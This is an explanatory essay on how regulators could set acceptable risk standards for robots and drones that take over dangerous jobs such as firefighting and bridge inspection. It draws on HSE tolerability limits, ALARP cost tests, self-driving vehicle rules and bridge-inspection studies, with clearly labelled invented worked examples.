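# Acceptable risk standards for autonomous systems that replace people in hazardous work

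## What changes when a machine takes over a dangerous job

An acceptable risk standard sets how much harm a machine may cause and still be approved for use. Such a standard is hard to write for robots that fight fires, search collapsed buildings or inspect bridges and power lines, because their purpose is to take a person out of danger. Removing the firefighter or inspector may eliminate the largest risk in the job, but it can raise or lower the risk to other people. An inspection drone may protect drivers by removing the need for a scaffold over the road, but it may also fall on them. Whoever approves the machine therefore has to choose between limiting total harm to what occurred with the human crew, limiting it to some lower figure, and limiting only the harm to passers-by.

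The Los Angeles Fire Department's own account, *Major Emergency Fire Erupts in Downtown LA* (2020), describes an October 2020 fire in the city's Fashion District that started in a one-storey commercial building full of rolled fabric and spread next door. More than 120 firefighters came. Some climbed onto the roofs and cut holes to let out the heat. Others cut open a rolling steel door and tried to push in towards the flames, but stacked textiles held them up and that part of the operation became defensive. The department also sent in a tracked, remote-controlled vehicle with a dozer blade, which cleared debris from inside the building. No civilians were hurt, and one firefighter went to hospital with a heat-related illness.

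People can clear that debris with hand tools, but they work under a roof that may collapse. The robot clears it with a blade while its operator stands well away.

### Four groups at risk

*Replaced workers* are the people who would have done the dangerous task, such as firefighters who would have entered a burning building. The machine eliminates their risk from that task, which the Los Angeles fire department considers the greatest value of its robots, according to Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026). *Remaining workers* still work near the machine or maintain it, including the operator, the mechanic and the crew who go in to retrieve it when it breaks down. In Los Angeles, nearly all of the 120 firefighters stayed in this group. *Bystanders* take no part in the operation but can be harmed by it, like a pedestrian across the street. Aviation rules use the term "uninvolved person". *Persons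 served* are the people the work is meant to protect, such as a resident trapped upstairs or a driver who crosses a bridge after an inspector has declared it sound.

One person can belong to two groups. A driver crossing a bridge that a drone is inspecting is a person served, because she depends on the inspection, but if the drone falls onto her windscreen, she is harmed as a bystander. An assessor has to count her once and state in which group, because a rule that covers only bystanders would include her death only if she were classed as one.

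The white paper *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), which deals with robots for radioactive and toxic sites, treats the risk as falling mainly on workers, meaning the system's users or operators, rather than on outsiders. That assumption is reasonable inside a fenced nuclear plant but less safe in general. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes a mission at a fire-damaged German chemical plant where a jolt from the robot might have set off a large explosion. It also lists bystanders among the people faulty robot software could harm.

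### Two measures of risk

In ordinary speech a risk is just something bad that may happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists several technical meanings besides, and the one that is now standard in many disciplines is an expected value: the probability of an accident multiplied by its severity. Analysts commonly measure severity in deaths. Suppose that on any one job there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a wall collapses and kills two firefighters. The risk is then

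1/10,000 × 2 = 0.0002 expected deaths per job,

or 20 deaths per 100,000 jobs. Injuries drop out of this measure unless the analyst gives them a weight of their own, so the heat illness in Los Angeles would leave no trace in it.

*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also separates risk from hazard. It defines a hazard as the potential of a thing to do harm, and risk as the chance that it harms someone. When a robot enters a burning warehouse in place of a firefighter, the weak roof is still a hazard, but nobody is under it to be hurt.

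Expected deaths describe a whole group or operation. *Individual risk* is the chance that a particular person dies from the activity in a given period, usually a year. If everyone in a group has the same exposure, each person's individual risk equals the group's expected deaths per year divided by the number of people in it. Exposure is rarely that even, and HSE notes that assessors mostly work with a hypothetical person in some fixed relation to the hazard. For a chemical plant, that might be someone who lives at the fence and never goes out.

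The two measures can favour different options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1.0, so minimising the total means choosing the first option. Many people would reject that option as unfair to the one person exposed.

### Remote control and autonomy

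Most machines that replace people in hazardous work are not, at present, autonomous. Under remote control, a person watches through the robot's cameras and commands its movements. An autonomous system makes decisions without a person's intervention. The white paper uses a robot vacuum cleaner to explain how this differs from automatic behaviour. An automatic cleaner follows the same path every time, while an autonomous one might decide not to clean because somebody in the house is asleep.

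*Robots in mine search and rescue operations* (Bakzadeh, Androulakis and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a ten-level scale of how control is divided between people and computers. At level 1, the computer plays no part in control. At level 5, it carries out its own suggestion if a human approves. At level 6, a human has only a limited time to veto the suggestion. At level 10, the computer decides everything and ignores people.

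Robots used at real fires and disasters are mostly near the bottom of that scale. Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025), in *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, surveyed 22 first responders in eight countries, most of whom thought that robot deployments were still not very advanced and that few robots in use could operate fully autonomously. The sample was small and recruited through the researchers' own contacts, but Bakzadeh and colleagues similarly find that mine rescue robots are still far from reliable autonomy and need human oversight. Even a team that has the software may be unable to use it. The robot at the German plant had an add-on module with functions to assist the operator, but the module needed a Wi-Fi link that the team could not set up in time, and it had no protection against corrosive air. The operators removed it and steered the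 robot manually from more than 200 metres away.

A wall that a robot pushes onto the pavement does the same damage whether a person or a program was steering. But a remote-controlled robot's safety record reflects the combined performance of the operator, the radio link and the vehicle, so it is weak evidence of how safely the same vehicle would operate under its own software. Human control also does not guarantee human-level safety. Lichtenfeld and colleagues call direct remote operation slow and prone to human error, and their operators had to steer through dark, debris-strewn rooms using three camera views.

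### A ledger for 100,000 jobs

These definitions make it possible to compare a crew and a robot on paper. The figures below are invented. They assume that the robot harms none of the remaining workers and that the people served fare equally well either way.

| Deaths per 100,000 jobs | Workers | Bystanders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human crew | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Robot | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Under a *human-level standard*, this robot can be approved only if it causes no more risk than the people it replaces. It easily passes if the standard applies to total deaths, which fall from 21 to 5, but fails if the standard applies to each group separately, because bystander deaths rise from 1 to 5. The robot causes a *risk transfer*, in which one group's risk goes down and another's goes up.

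A *stricter standard* requires the machine to cause less risk than the crew and must specify how much less. The robot's total risk is about 24 per cent of the crew's, so it would pass if the limit were half the crew's total and fail if the limit were a tenth.

A *bystander-only standard* doesn't count the 20 worker deaths, so the result depends entirely on the ceiling. The robot passes with a ceiling of 10 bystander deaths per 100,000 jobs but fails with a ceiling of 2, which the human crew would meet despite losing 20 of its own members. Rejecting the robot in that case looks perverse if the aim is to save lives overall. It looks more sensible to someone who thinks that workers' safety is a matter for them and their employer, and that the approval of a machine should protect people who never had a say.

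The names of the three standards suggest three points on one scale of severity, which is misleading. "Human-level" and "stricter" say how low the risk must be. "Bystanders only" says whose risk counts, and it fixes no level at all. Adding the groups together or keeping them apart also belongs to the question of whose risk counts, since in a sum the safety of a worker can pay for the death of a passer-by. Any answer about whose risk counts will go with any answer about how low it must be:

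| Whose deaths count | No more than the crew's | At most a tenth of the crew's | Fixed ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, added together | Pass (5 against 21) | Fail (5 against 2.1) | Pass (5 against 10) |
| Each group's, separately | Fail (bystanders: 5 against 1) | Fail (bystanders: 5 against 0.1) | Pass (0 and 5 against 10 each) |
| Bystanders' only | Fail (5 against 1) | Fail (5 against 0.1) | Pass (5 against 10) |

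The last two rows agree only because this robot kills no workers. If it also caused 25 deaths among mechanics and recovery crews, a regulator using the fixed ceiling of 10 would still approve it if they counted only bystanders, but not if they counted workers in either way. The table also shows that someone who wants robots to be safer than people can agree with someone who wants to count only bystanders. Both could accept a rule that a robot may cause at most half as many bystander deaths as the crew did.

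The figures in such a ledger depend on the assessor's choices, most importantly the *baseline*, the alternative to which the assessor compares the machine. The 20 worker deaths belong in the crew's row only if a crew would have gone in. Route Fifty (2020), a news site for state and local government, reported that commanders in Los Angeles had ordered the firefighters out of the buildings after three hours, and that the robot then pushed in through the doors. If the alternative at that stage was an empty building, the robot didn't protect any firefighters from a collapsing roof. Its 5 bystander deaths would then need a different justification, such as that it stopped the fire from reaching other people.

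The assumption about persons served can also be wrong. A Los Angeles fire captain told reporters that the robot suits buildings that may collapse and have nobody inside who needs rescue. It is fair to leave persons served out of the count for those buildings, but not for buildings with people inside. If 30 trapped residents died per 100,000 jobs with a human crew and 50 died with a slower robot, total deaths would be 51 with the crew and 55 with the robot, and the robot would fail even the most lenient reading of the human-level standard.

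A robot may also do more jobs than crews did, because a fire department may send it to places where it would never have risked a crew. If the robot does five times as many jobs at the same death rate per job as in the ledger, it kills 25 bystanders in the time in which using crews would have led to 21 deaths in total. Whether that is worse depends on what the extra jobs achieve.

The number of deaths per job also doesn't show how the risk is spread. Suppose the 100,000 jobs fall within one year and 40,000 firefighters share them equally. With human crews, each firefighter's risk is 20 in 40,000, or 1 in 2,000 a year. If the robot's 5 deaths fall at random among 2 million people who live or work near the sites, each person's risk is 1 in 400,000 a year. But if the robots do nearly all their work in a few industrial districts with 5,000 neighbours in total, each neighbour's risk is 1 in 1,000,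 twice the firefighters' risk with human crews. The total is 5 deaths in both cases, so a regulator who capped only the total would have to approve both or neither. HSE considers both the risk to individuals and the wider concerns a hazard raises in society.

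## How regulators decide that a risk is tolerable

To protect people like the 5,000 neighbours in that industrial district, HSE limits each person's risk. It enforces the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which covers harm from work to the public as well as to workers, so its method applies to a firefighter, a robot's mechanic and a passer-by.

The method began with nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE published them in 1988 as *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, revised them in 1992, and extended them in 2001 to the other industries it regulates. HSE says the framework's principles have not changed and that it still relies on them.

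In this framework, people *accept* a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. They *tolerate* a risk when they live with it to get some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and expect that person to keep reducing it where possible.

### Three regions and three criteria

HSE sorts risks into three regions. It rules out an activity in the *unacceptable* region, whatever the benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue the activity. An activity in the *tolerable* region may go ahead if the operator has assessed the risk properly, has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and reviews it periodically. Risks in the *broadly acceptable* region are about as small as those people ignore in daily life. HSE does not usually press for further reductions there, but employers are still legally required to take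 reasonably practicable precautions.

The regions are based on three criteria that regulators have also used separately. An equity criterion gives everyone a right to some level of protection, usually through a limit on the risk any individual may face. Under a utility criterion, regulators compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. A technology criterion requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances.

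The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) thinks none of the three criteria, equity, utility and technology, works in every case by itself. Equity-based limits push assessors towards worst-case scenarios that bear little resemblance to reality. Utility sets no upper limit on the risk one person may have to bear. A technology-based rule would make furniture manufacturers keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. HSE therefore applies equity where risks are unacceptable and mainly utility below that level, with technology as a supplement throughout.

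For a robot, this means that saving firefighters' lives can justify some added risk to the neighbours. But if a neighbour's risk reaches the unacceptable region, saving any number of firefighters will not normally justify it.

### Where the limits lie

HSE gives figures for the boundaries only where the harm is death:

| Yearly risk of death to one person | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
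| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

These limits change the conclusion drawn from the invented ledger for 100,000 jobs. The firefighters' risk of 1 in 2,000 a year is within the limit for workers. The neighbours in the industrial district face a risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit for the public, which would normally rule out the robot there even though it cuts total deaths from 21 to 5. If the deaths are instead spread among 2 million people, each person's risk is 1 in 400,000, which is tolerable if it is also ALARP.

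The workers' figure is based on HSE's 1992 judgement that about 1 in 1,000 a year was the highest risk that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, faced higher risks. The figure of 1 in a million was roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, a risk that does not lead people to change their behaviour.

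HSE calls these figures guidelines, to be applied with common sense, and concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". It derived the limits for the activities that are hardest to control, and the risks in most British industries are much lower. In 1999/2000 the death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying. But those are averages over whole industries, and robots are most likely to replace people in the dangerous trades within them, such as roofing.

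Another reason the limits rarely affect decisions is that a hazard severe enough to reach them usually alarms the public first, and HSE takes that alarm into account separately. HSE also considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This criterion would matter more than any limit on individual risk for a robot that might set off an explosion in a chemical plant next to a housing estate.

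HSE also allows emergency services to enter the unacceptable region briefly to save life. A risk above 1 in 1,000 therefore doesn't by itself mean that a fire brigade must keep people out of a building or send a robot instead.

The figures do not specify what counts as a single source of risk. In 1992, HSE described the public limit as the most risk that anyone should tolerate from any one large industrial plant. A plant has a fixed site and an owner, but robots move about, and a resident might live under the flight paths of three companies' inspection drones. If the limit applies to each company separately, her total risk could be three times as high as if it applied to all the drones together.

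### The tenfold gap

HSE sets stricter limits on the risk of death for the public than for workers, for the same reasons it gave when it explained the limits on radiation doses. Workers know about the risks they run and have some choice about taking them, while members of the public can't choose whether to be exposed, and some are especially susceptible.

Distinctions based on knowledge and choice apply well to robots. A firefighter is trained and paid to enter burning buildings, while a pedestrian may not know that a machine is working on the roof above her. But the difference is one of degree. HSE says only that workers have "some choices", and an employee who would lose her job by refusing a task has fewer than a pedestrian who can read a warning sign and cross the road. The later discussion of risk transfer covers how much moral weight this difference deserves.

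Susceptibility matters a great deal for radiation, which is more dangerous to some people than to others. It matters less for falling masonry, which kills healthy adults too. It still matters somewhat, because a child or a frail person might be slower to get out of the way, and passers-by don't wear helmets.

The factor of ten was HSE's judgment and does not follow from any of this. HSE held that the public's limit had to be at least ten times lower than the workers', and remarked that the resulting 1 in 10,000 happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. By 1999 the yearly risk of death on the roads had fallen to 1 in 16,800, according to HSE's 2001 figures, but HSE left the limit unchanged. HSE evidently used the traffic comparison to make the figure look familiar, not to set it.

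HSE also considered a stricter limit for the public of 1 in 100,000, suggested by Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point. It kept 1 in 10,000 as the general limit but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear power stations, because new stations could broadly achieve it. The figure for the public is therefore ten times stricter than the limit for workers in industry generally, and a hundred times stricter for a new reactor. A regulator could similarly set a tighter benchmark for new robots than for older equipment if the new robots could meet it.

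### As low as reasonably practicable

Since few activities come near the upper limits, most decisions depend on whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The employer must avert the risk unless it can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to it.

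The ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test deliberately favours safety. An employer can reject a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so a precaution that costs slightly more than it is worth is still required, even though it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

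In most cases nobody calculates anything. Inspectors compare the employer's precautions with recognised good practice, and an employer who wants to do something else has to show that it is at least as effective. But new technology may have no established good practice, and then the employer has to go back to first principles and compare the risk with the sacrifice. For a precaution that prevents deaths, the rule comes to this:

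highest cost the employer must bear = expected deaths prevented × value of preventing a death × disproportion factor

The *value of preventing a death* is the sum of what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, not the price of anyone's life. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay £10 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1 million and could expect one fewer death. In 2001 HSE used a value of about £1 million, which it took from the appraisal of road schemes.

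The *disproportion factor* is how many times greater than the benefit the cost of a safety measure can be before it is grossly disproportionate. Neither the courts nor HSE has set a fixed value. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an instruction to inspectors of major hazards such as chemical plants, gives a factor of 10 or more where the risk is on the edge of the unacceptable region, and 1 or perhaps 2 where it is close to broadly acceptable. HSE reports that nuclear inspectors have started from a factor of up to 3 for workers and, for the public, 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high. The nuclear figures therefore give the public more protection than workers in how much an employer must spend to reduce risk below the limits, in addition to the greater protection in the limits themselves.

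The cost includes buying, running and maintaining the equipment, less any savings the employer actually makes. Whether the employer can afford it is irrelevant, so a small inspection firm has to pay wherever a large one would.

### The price of a robot

Suppose that ten workers each face a 1 in 1,000 risk of death every year, and that a robot would remove this risk for ten years. It would prevent

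10 × 10 × 1/1,000 = 0.1 expected deaths.

Prices and incomes have risen since 2001, so take £2 million as a round value for preventing a death. The workers are exactly at the edge of the unacceptable region, which calls for a factor of 10. The employer must then buy the robot at any cost up to about

0.1 × £2 million × 10 = £2 million.

A robot that costs £2.5 million over its life but saves £700,000 in running costs has a net cost of £1.8 million, and the employer would have to buy it.

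The ceiling depends heavily on the factor. It falls to £600,000 with the nuclear inspectors' factor of 3 for workers, and to £200,000 with a factor of 1. Discounting at HSE's effective rate for safety benefits, 1.5 per cent a year, only reduces the £2 million to just under £1.9 million. The estimate of the risk matters as much as the factor. HSE warns its inspectors that the estimated frequency of an accident may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

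The example is also extreme. At the average construction risk of 1 in 21,438, the same robot would prevent fewer than 0.005 deaths in ten years. Its ceiling would be about £93,000 with a factor of 10 and £28,000 with a factor of 3. Counting injuries would raise these figures, since HSE gives them a money value too. Still, the duty to buy a robot is strong only for work far more dangerous than the average in a dangerous industry. The duty also weakens as other precautions improve. If better ropes and harnesses had already cut the ten workers' risk to 1 in 10,000, the robot could prevent only a tenth as many deaths as in the example, and the ceiling would be at most £200,000.

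An employer might try to get the same effect by sharing the work among a hundred people, each of whom would then face a risk of only 1 in 10,000 a year. The expected number of deaths would stay at 0.1. Because HSE assesses the risk to a hypothetical person instead of the actual staff, rotating the staff doesn't make a job look safer.

### When the robot endangers someone else

So far the robot has harmed nobody. If it adds risk for other people, HSE tells its inspectors to set that added risk against the benefits of the measure. Suppose the robot causes 0.04 expected deaths among the public over the ten years. The net saving is 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.06 deaths, and the ceiling falls to

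0.06 × £2 million × 10 = £1.2 million.

This subtraction gives a worker's death and a passer-by's death the same weight. If an assessor instead applied the nuclear inspectors' factors, 3 for workers and 10 for the public, the benefit would be 0.3 units and the harm 0.4, and the employer would have no duty to buy the robot at any price. HSE doesn't tell inspectors to do this, and the factors are meant for weighing money against safety, not one group against another. But the example shows that whether the employer has a duty to buy the robot can depend on the choice to subtract deaths one for one.

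In the example in HSE's instruction, a chemical company stops storing a dangerous substance in bulk and brings it in by the drum. People outside the site are safer because less of the substance is kept there, but the operators who have to change the drums are at greater risk. This moves risk from the public to workers, whom HSE's limits protect less strictly, whereas a robot typically moves it from workers to the public. The wording of the rule covers transfers in either direction, and HSE elsewhere mentions one that resembles the robot's, in which extractor fans clear the air in a workplace but may blow the contaminant into the neighbourhood. HSE says that it examines the trade-off in such cases, but it does not say that a transfer towards the public needs a stronger justification.

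To protect the public, inspectors also have to consider the risks to employees and the risks to everyone else separately, and each must be ALARP. Suppose barriers and a lookout costing £100,000 would prevent 0.03 of the 0.04 public deaths. Even with a factor of only 2, they are worth 0.03 × £2 million × 2 = £120,000, so the employer has to pay for them even though the robot has already made the job safer overall.

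The limit on individual risk also applies. The robot's 0.04 public deaths over ten years average 0.004 a year. If 40 neighbours share that risk equally, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed each year, which is the limit. With fewer than 40 neighbours the risk would be unacceptable, and with more than 4,000 it would be broadly acceptable, although the calculation of the robot's price is the same in every case.

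HSE's approach therefore doesn't exactly match any of the three standards for robots. It counts everyone's risk, as the human-level standard does, and lets one group's gain offset another's loss. But bystanders' risk may be higher than it was with the human crew, provided that it stays under the limit and the employer has taken every reasonably practicable precaution.

The legal groups also differ from those that matter for robots. The Act separates an employer's own staff from everyone else. A contractor's mechanic who climbs into a damaged building to retrieve a robot is a remaining worker, but for the company that hired the contractor, the Act puts him in the same category as a pedestrian.

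### Could the law require an employer to replace its workers?

In principle, if a robot's net cost is below the ceiling, an employer who keeps sending people has not made their risk as low as reasonably practicable. The burden of proof is on the employer. It is heavier for major hazards, where HSE instructs inspectors to expect new technology unless the employer can show gross disproportion "unequivocally". An employer also may not pick a cheaper option that protects people less if the better one is reasonably practicable.

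The duty to use robots would probably arrive slowly. HSE tells its staff that the best available control is not automatically a reasonably practicable one, and that a high standard does not become compulsory because a few employers have adopted it. A British fire brigade would not be breaking the law just because another brigade had bought a robot. But once HSE recognises the use of robots for a task as good practice, an employer who wanted to send people would have to show that doing so was at least as safe, which might be very difficult when the alternative sends nobody in.

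Some critics think this mechanism already demands too much. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), by a government taskforce, describes ALARP in the nuclear industry as a ratchet that forces risks ever lower for negligible benefit. In one case, a reactor designer added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. In another, an inspector objected to the position of a fuel pool, and some proposed alternatives would have increased the risk. The complaint is about nuclear plants, where risks to the public are already tiny, and it is much weaker for a worker whose risk is near the 1 in 1,000 limit.

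The taskforce also wants to replace the gross disproportion test with one of what is proportionate. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, links this proposal to *Baker v Quantum*, in which a judge called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that the government intends to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of the wider framework.

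Such a change could considerably affect the use of robots if it extended beyond the nuclear industry. If "proportionate" came to mean that employers need not spend more on a precaution than it is worth, the employer in the worked example would have to buy the robot only if it cost no more than £200,000, or £120,000 if it endangered the public as described. Many robots that are compulsory at a factor of 10 would become optional.

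American workplace law has no comparable table of tolerable yearly risks. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. When the government cites an employer under this general duty, it must show that there was a feasible way to reduce the hazard, whereas a British employer must show that there was no reasonably practicable way to do so. In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court's lead opinion suggested, as an illustration rather than a limit, that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant.

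The American general duty also protects only the employer's own employees. A company that replaced its bridge inspectors with drones would remove the hazard to the inspectors, but the duty would not cover a pedestrian below. She would have to rely on other law, such as the aviation rules on flying over people.

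## Matching the human record, and the case of bridge inspection

A state that inspects a bridge with a drone instead of a person has to decide how many cracks the drone may miss. Under the human-level standard, the answer depends on this comparison:

machine's expected deaths ≤ human crew's expected deaths, over the same jobs.

A regulator has to make three choices before it can apply this rule. The first is whether to compare total deaths or the deaths in each group, since the two comparisons gave opposite results in the ledger for 100,000 jobs. The second is whether to compare the machine with the average worker or with a careful and competent one. The third is whether to assume that the worker has only a torch and good eyesight, or the best tools available.

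Falls and passing traffic endanger bridge inspectors. The main danger to everyone else is a defect that the inspector misses, because the bridge may then collapse under the drivers who rely on it. The expected deaths from missed cracks are

dangerous cracks × share missed × chance that a missed crack causes a collapse × deaths per collapse.

The figures below are invented. Suppose that the bridges in 100,000 inspections have 200 dangerous cracks in total, that 1 in 100 missed cracks causes a collapse before the next inspection, and that each collapse kills ten drivers. Suppose also that three inspectors die doing this work.

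| Who inspects | Cracks missed | Drivers killed | Inspectors killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average inspectors | 20% | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Careful and competent inspectors | 10% | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| The same, with ultrasonic equipment | 5% | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Drone | 30% | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The drone passes only if the regulator compares it with average inspectors and considers total deaths. By that standard it may miss up to 35 per cent of the cracks, because saving three inspectors' lives would offset the deaths of three more drivers. If the regulator considers drivers' deaths separately, the drone may miss no more than 20, 10 or 5 per cent, depending on which inspectors it has to match.

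### Two wordings from road traffic

Lawmakers have had to choose between these readings for self-driving cars. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister, held that the state may license automated driving only if it can be expected to bring "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this a "positive balance of risks". Taken literally, this standard is slightly stricter than parity, because a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would not diminish harm. The commission did not say how large the reduction must be, or whether the comparison is with an average human driver.

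The word "balance" suggests comparing totals, but other parts of the commission's report suggest comparing risks group by group. The commission forbids offsetting one victim against another in an unavoidable accident, and says that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who have no part in them. It thinks programming cars to minimise casualties could be justified if this reduced the risk to every road user equally. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but lowers everyone's risk. These passages concern how a car behaves in an emergency, not whether it should be licensed. If a regulator applied the same reasoning to licensing, the drone in the table would fail, because it makes inspectors safer but drivers less safe.

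Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to aim for automated vehicles to achieve a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and ...". The government must also aim for better road safety overall than there would be without the vehicles. In June 2026 it published draft principles in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft makes equivalence with careful and competent drivers the minimum standard. The government considers this higher than the average driver's standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

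The draft also says that self-driving vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This is close to a group-by-group comparison, but "disproportionate" allows some increase. A drone that raised drivers' deaths from 4 to 6 would probably fail such a rule, but one that raised them to 4.1 might not.

"Careful and competent" is also hard to measure. The Law Commissions, the official law reform advisers, had earlier proposed three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who is never at fault in an accident, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The government has now decided against a numerical target, partly because early deployments will be too small to show statistically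 whether a vehicle meets it. Instead, assessors will look for the behaviour of a good driver, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather.

Bridge owners could write a similar list of good habits for inspectors, such as getting close to each weld, lighting it properly, and looking at it from several angles. But such a list can safely replace a record of results only if inspectors with those habits find the cracks.

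### How many cracks people find

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which sets national rules for inspecting highway bridges, tested this directly. In its study *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (2001), researchers gave 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies ten tasks at seven bridges. Six were routine inspections, which involve rating the deck, superstructure and substructure from 0 to 9. Two were in-depth inspections, which involve looking for particular defects at close range. For the last two, inspectors followed their own states' procedures. Otherwise everyone had the same instructions and tools, and observers recorded how each person worked.

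The inspectors' ratings varied widely, with each part of a bridge receiving four or five different ratings on average. The researchers estimated that 95 per cent of ratings would fall within two points of the average, so if the average for a deck is 5, about one inspector in twenty would rate it below 3 or above 7.

The in-depth results were worse. In one task, 44 inspectors used a lift to examine part of a steel bridge with 174 places where a weld might crack. Seven had visible marks, 5 to 30 millimetres long, that the researchers called crack indications. The inspectors had 304 chances to report one and did so 12 times, a detection rate of 3.9 per cent. Only seven of the 44 inspectors, or 16 per cent, found any. In another task, 3 of 42 inspectors found a crack indication that the researchers had planted.

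After the trial, the researchers tested the seven marks with dye and magnetic particles and found no sign of a crack in any of them, so the marks were probably not real cracks. The 3.9 per cent therefore measures how often inspectors reported marks that looked like small cracks, which is what an in-depth inspection is for, but not how often they would miss a crack capable of bringing down a bridge. Larger defects were easier to see. Inspectors reported 24 per cent of the loose bolts, and 66 per cent of inspectors noted the failing paint.

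The inspectors rarely raised false alarms, reporting a crack at 43 of the 7,234 sound places they looked at (0.6 per cent). Yet only 12 of their 55 reports (22 per cent) were correct, because sound welds far outnumbered marked ones. Software that found 95 per cent of the marks and raised a false alarm at 5 per cent of the sound places would also produce many false reports, with about seven correct and eight false on this bridge. Somebody would have to check all fifteen, perhaps from the same lift, which would put a worker back into the danger that the machine was meant to remove.

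These results make the choice between an average and a careful inspector seem very important, but they don't show exactly how well a careful one would do. The seven inspectors who found any of the marks each found only about a quarter of them on average. Even that probably overstates their skill, because selecting people who did well on one test also selects for luck.

Observers put the seven inspectors at an average of 33 centimetres from the welds, against 2.8 metres for those who reported no defects of any kind. The seven also varied their viewing angle more, and all of them had described themselves as having little or no fear of heights, compared with 68 per cent of the whole group. These are correlations in a small group, but they suggest that the danger to the inspector and the danger to drivers are connected, because someone who is uneasy on a lift may stay further from the steel and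 see less. A drone pilot standing on the bank doesn't have that problem but has others, such as judging a hairline crack from a screen.

### The Interstate 40 bridge

The Hernando de Soto Bridge carries Interstate 40 across the Mississippi at Memphis. Steel tie girders hold the ends of its arches together, and engineers expect the whole span to fall if one girder breaks completely. On 11 May 2021, a contractor's inspector found one of the girders more than half severed and called emergency services. The authorities stopped traffic within hours, nobody was hurt, and the bridge stayed closed for nearly three months.

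The fracture in the I-40 bridge had been visible for years. UALR Public Radio's *How authorities missed the flaw that nearly brought down the I-40 bridge* (2022) reports that a kayaker photographed it in 2016 from 120 feet below. Five annual state inspections in a row missed the crack, even though the state's rules required someone to get within arm's length of the girder. One employee was responsible for that part of the bridge for four of those inspections, and a colleague missed the crack in 2018.

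A drone had filmed the damage too. ARDOT (2021), the Arkansas transportation department, explained that a contractor shot the video in May 2019 while inspecting the cables and the upper part of the bridge, not the steel below. The camera had recorded a fracture that threatened the whole span, and for two years nobody acted on it. A drone protects drivers only if every step after the flight works as well:

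chance of action = chance that the camera records the crack × chance that someone recognises it × chance that someone then acts.

If the camera records 90 per cent of cracks but reviewers recognise only half of those, the system catches at most 45 per cent. A regulator applying the human-level standard therefore has to compare the crew with the drone, its software, its reviewers and the office that receives their reports, taken together. Software that searched every frame might have flagged the Memphis crack even though the contractor was looking for something else, but someone would still have had to respond to the flag.

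ARDOT dismissed the inspector, but its later review also blamed management. Equipment World's *Inspection Failure* reports that managers had not dealt properly with colleagues' complaints about him and had not rotated the inspection teams. According to ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection*, the inspector said that worries about the safety of the access equipment had kept him from spotting the fracture, but the department rejected his account. If he was right, the risk to him also put drivers at risk, and a drone sent to look at that girder could have reduced both risks.

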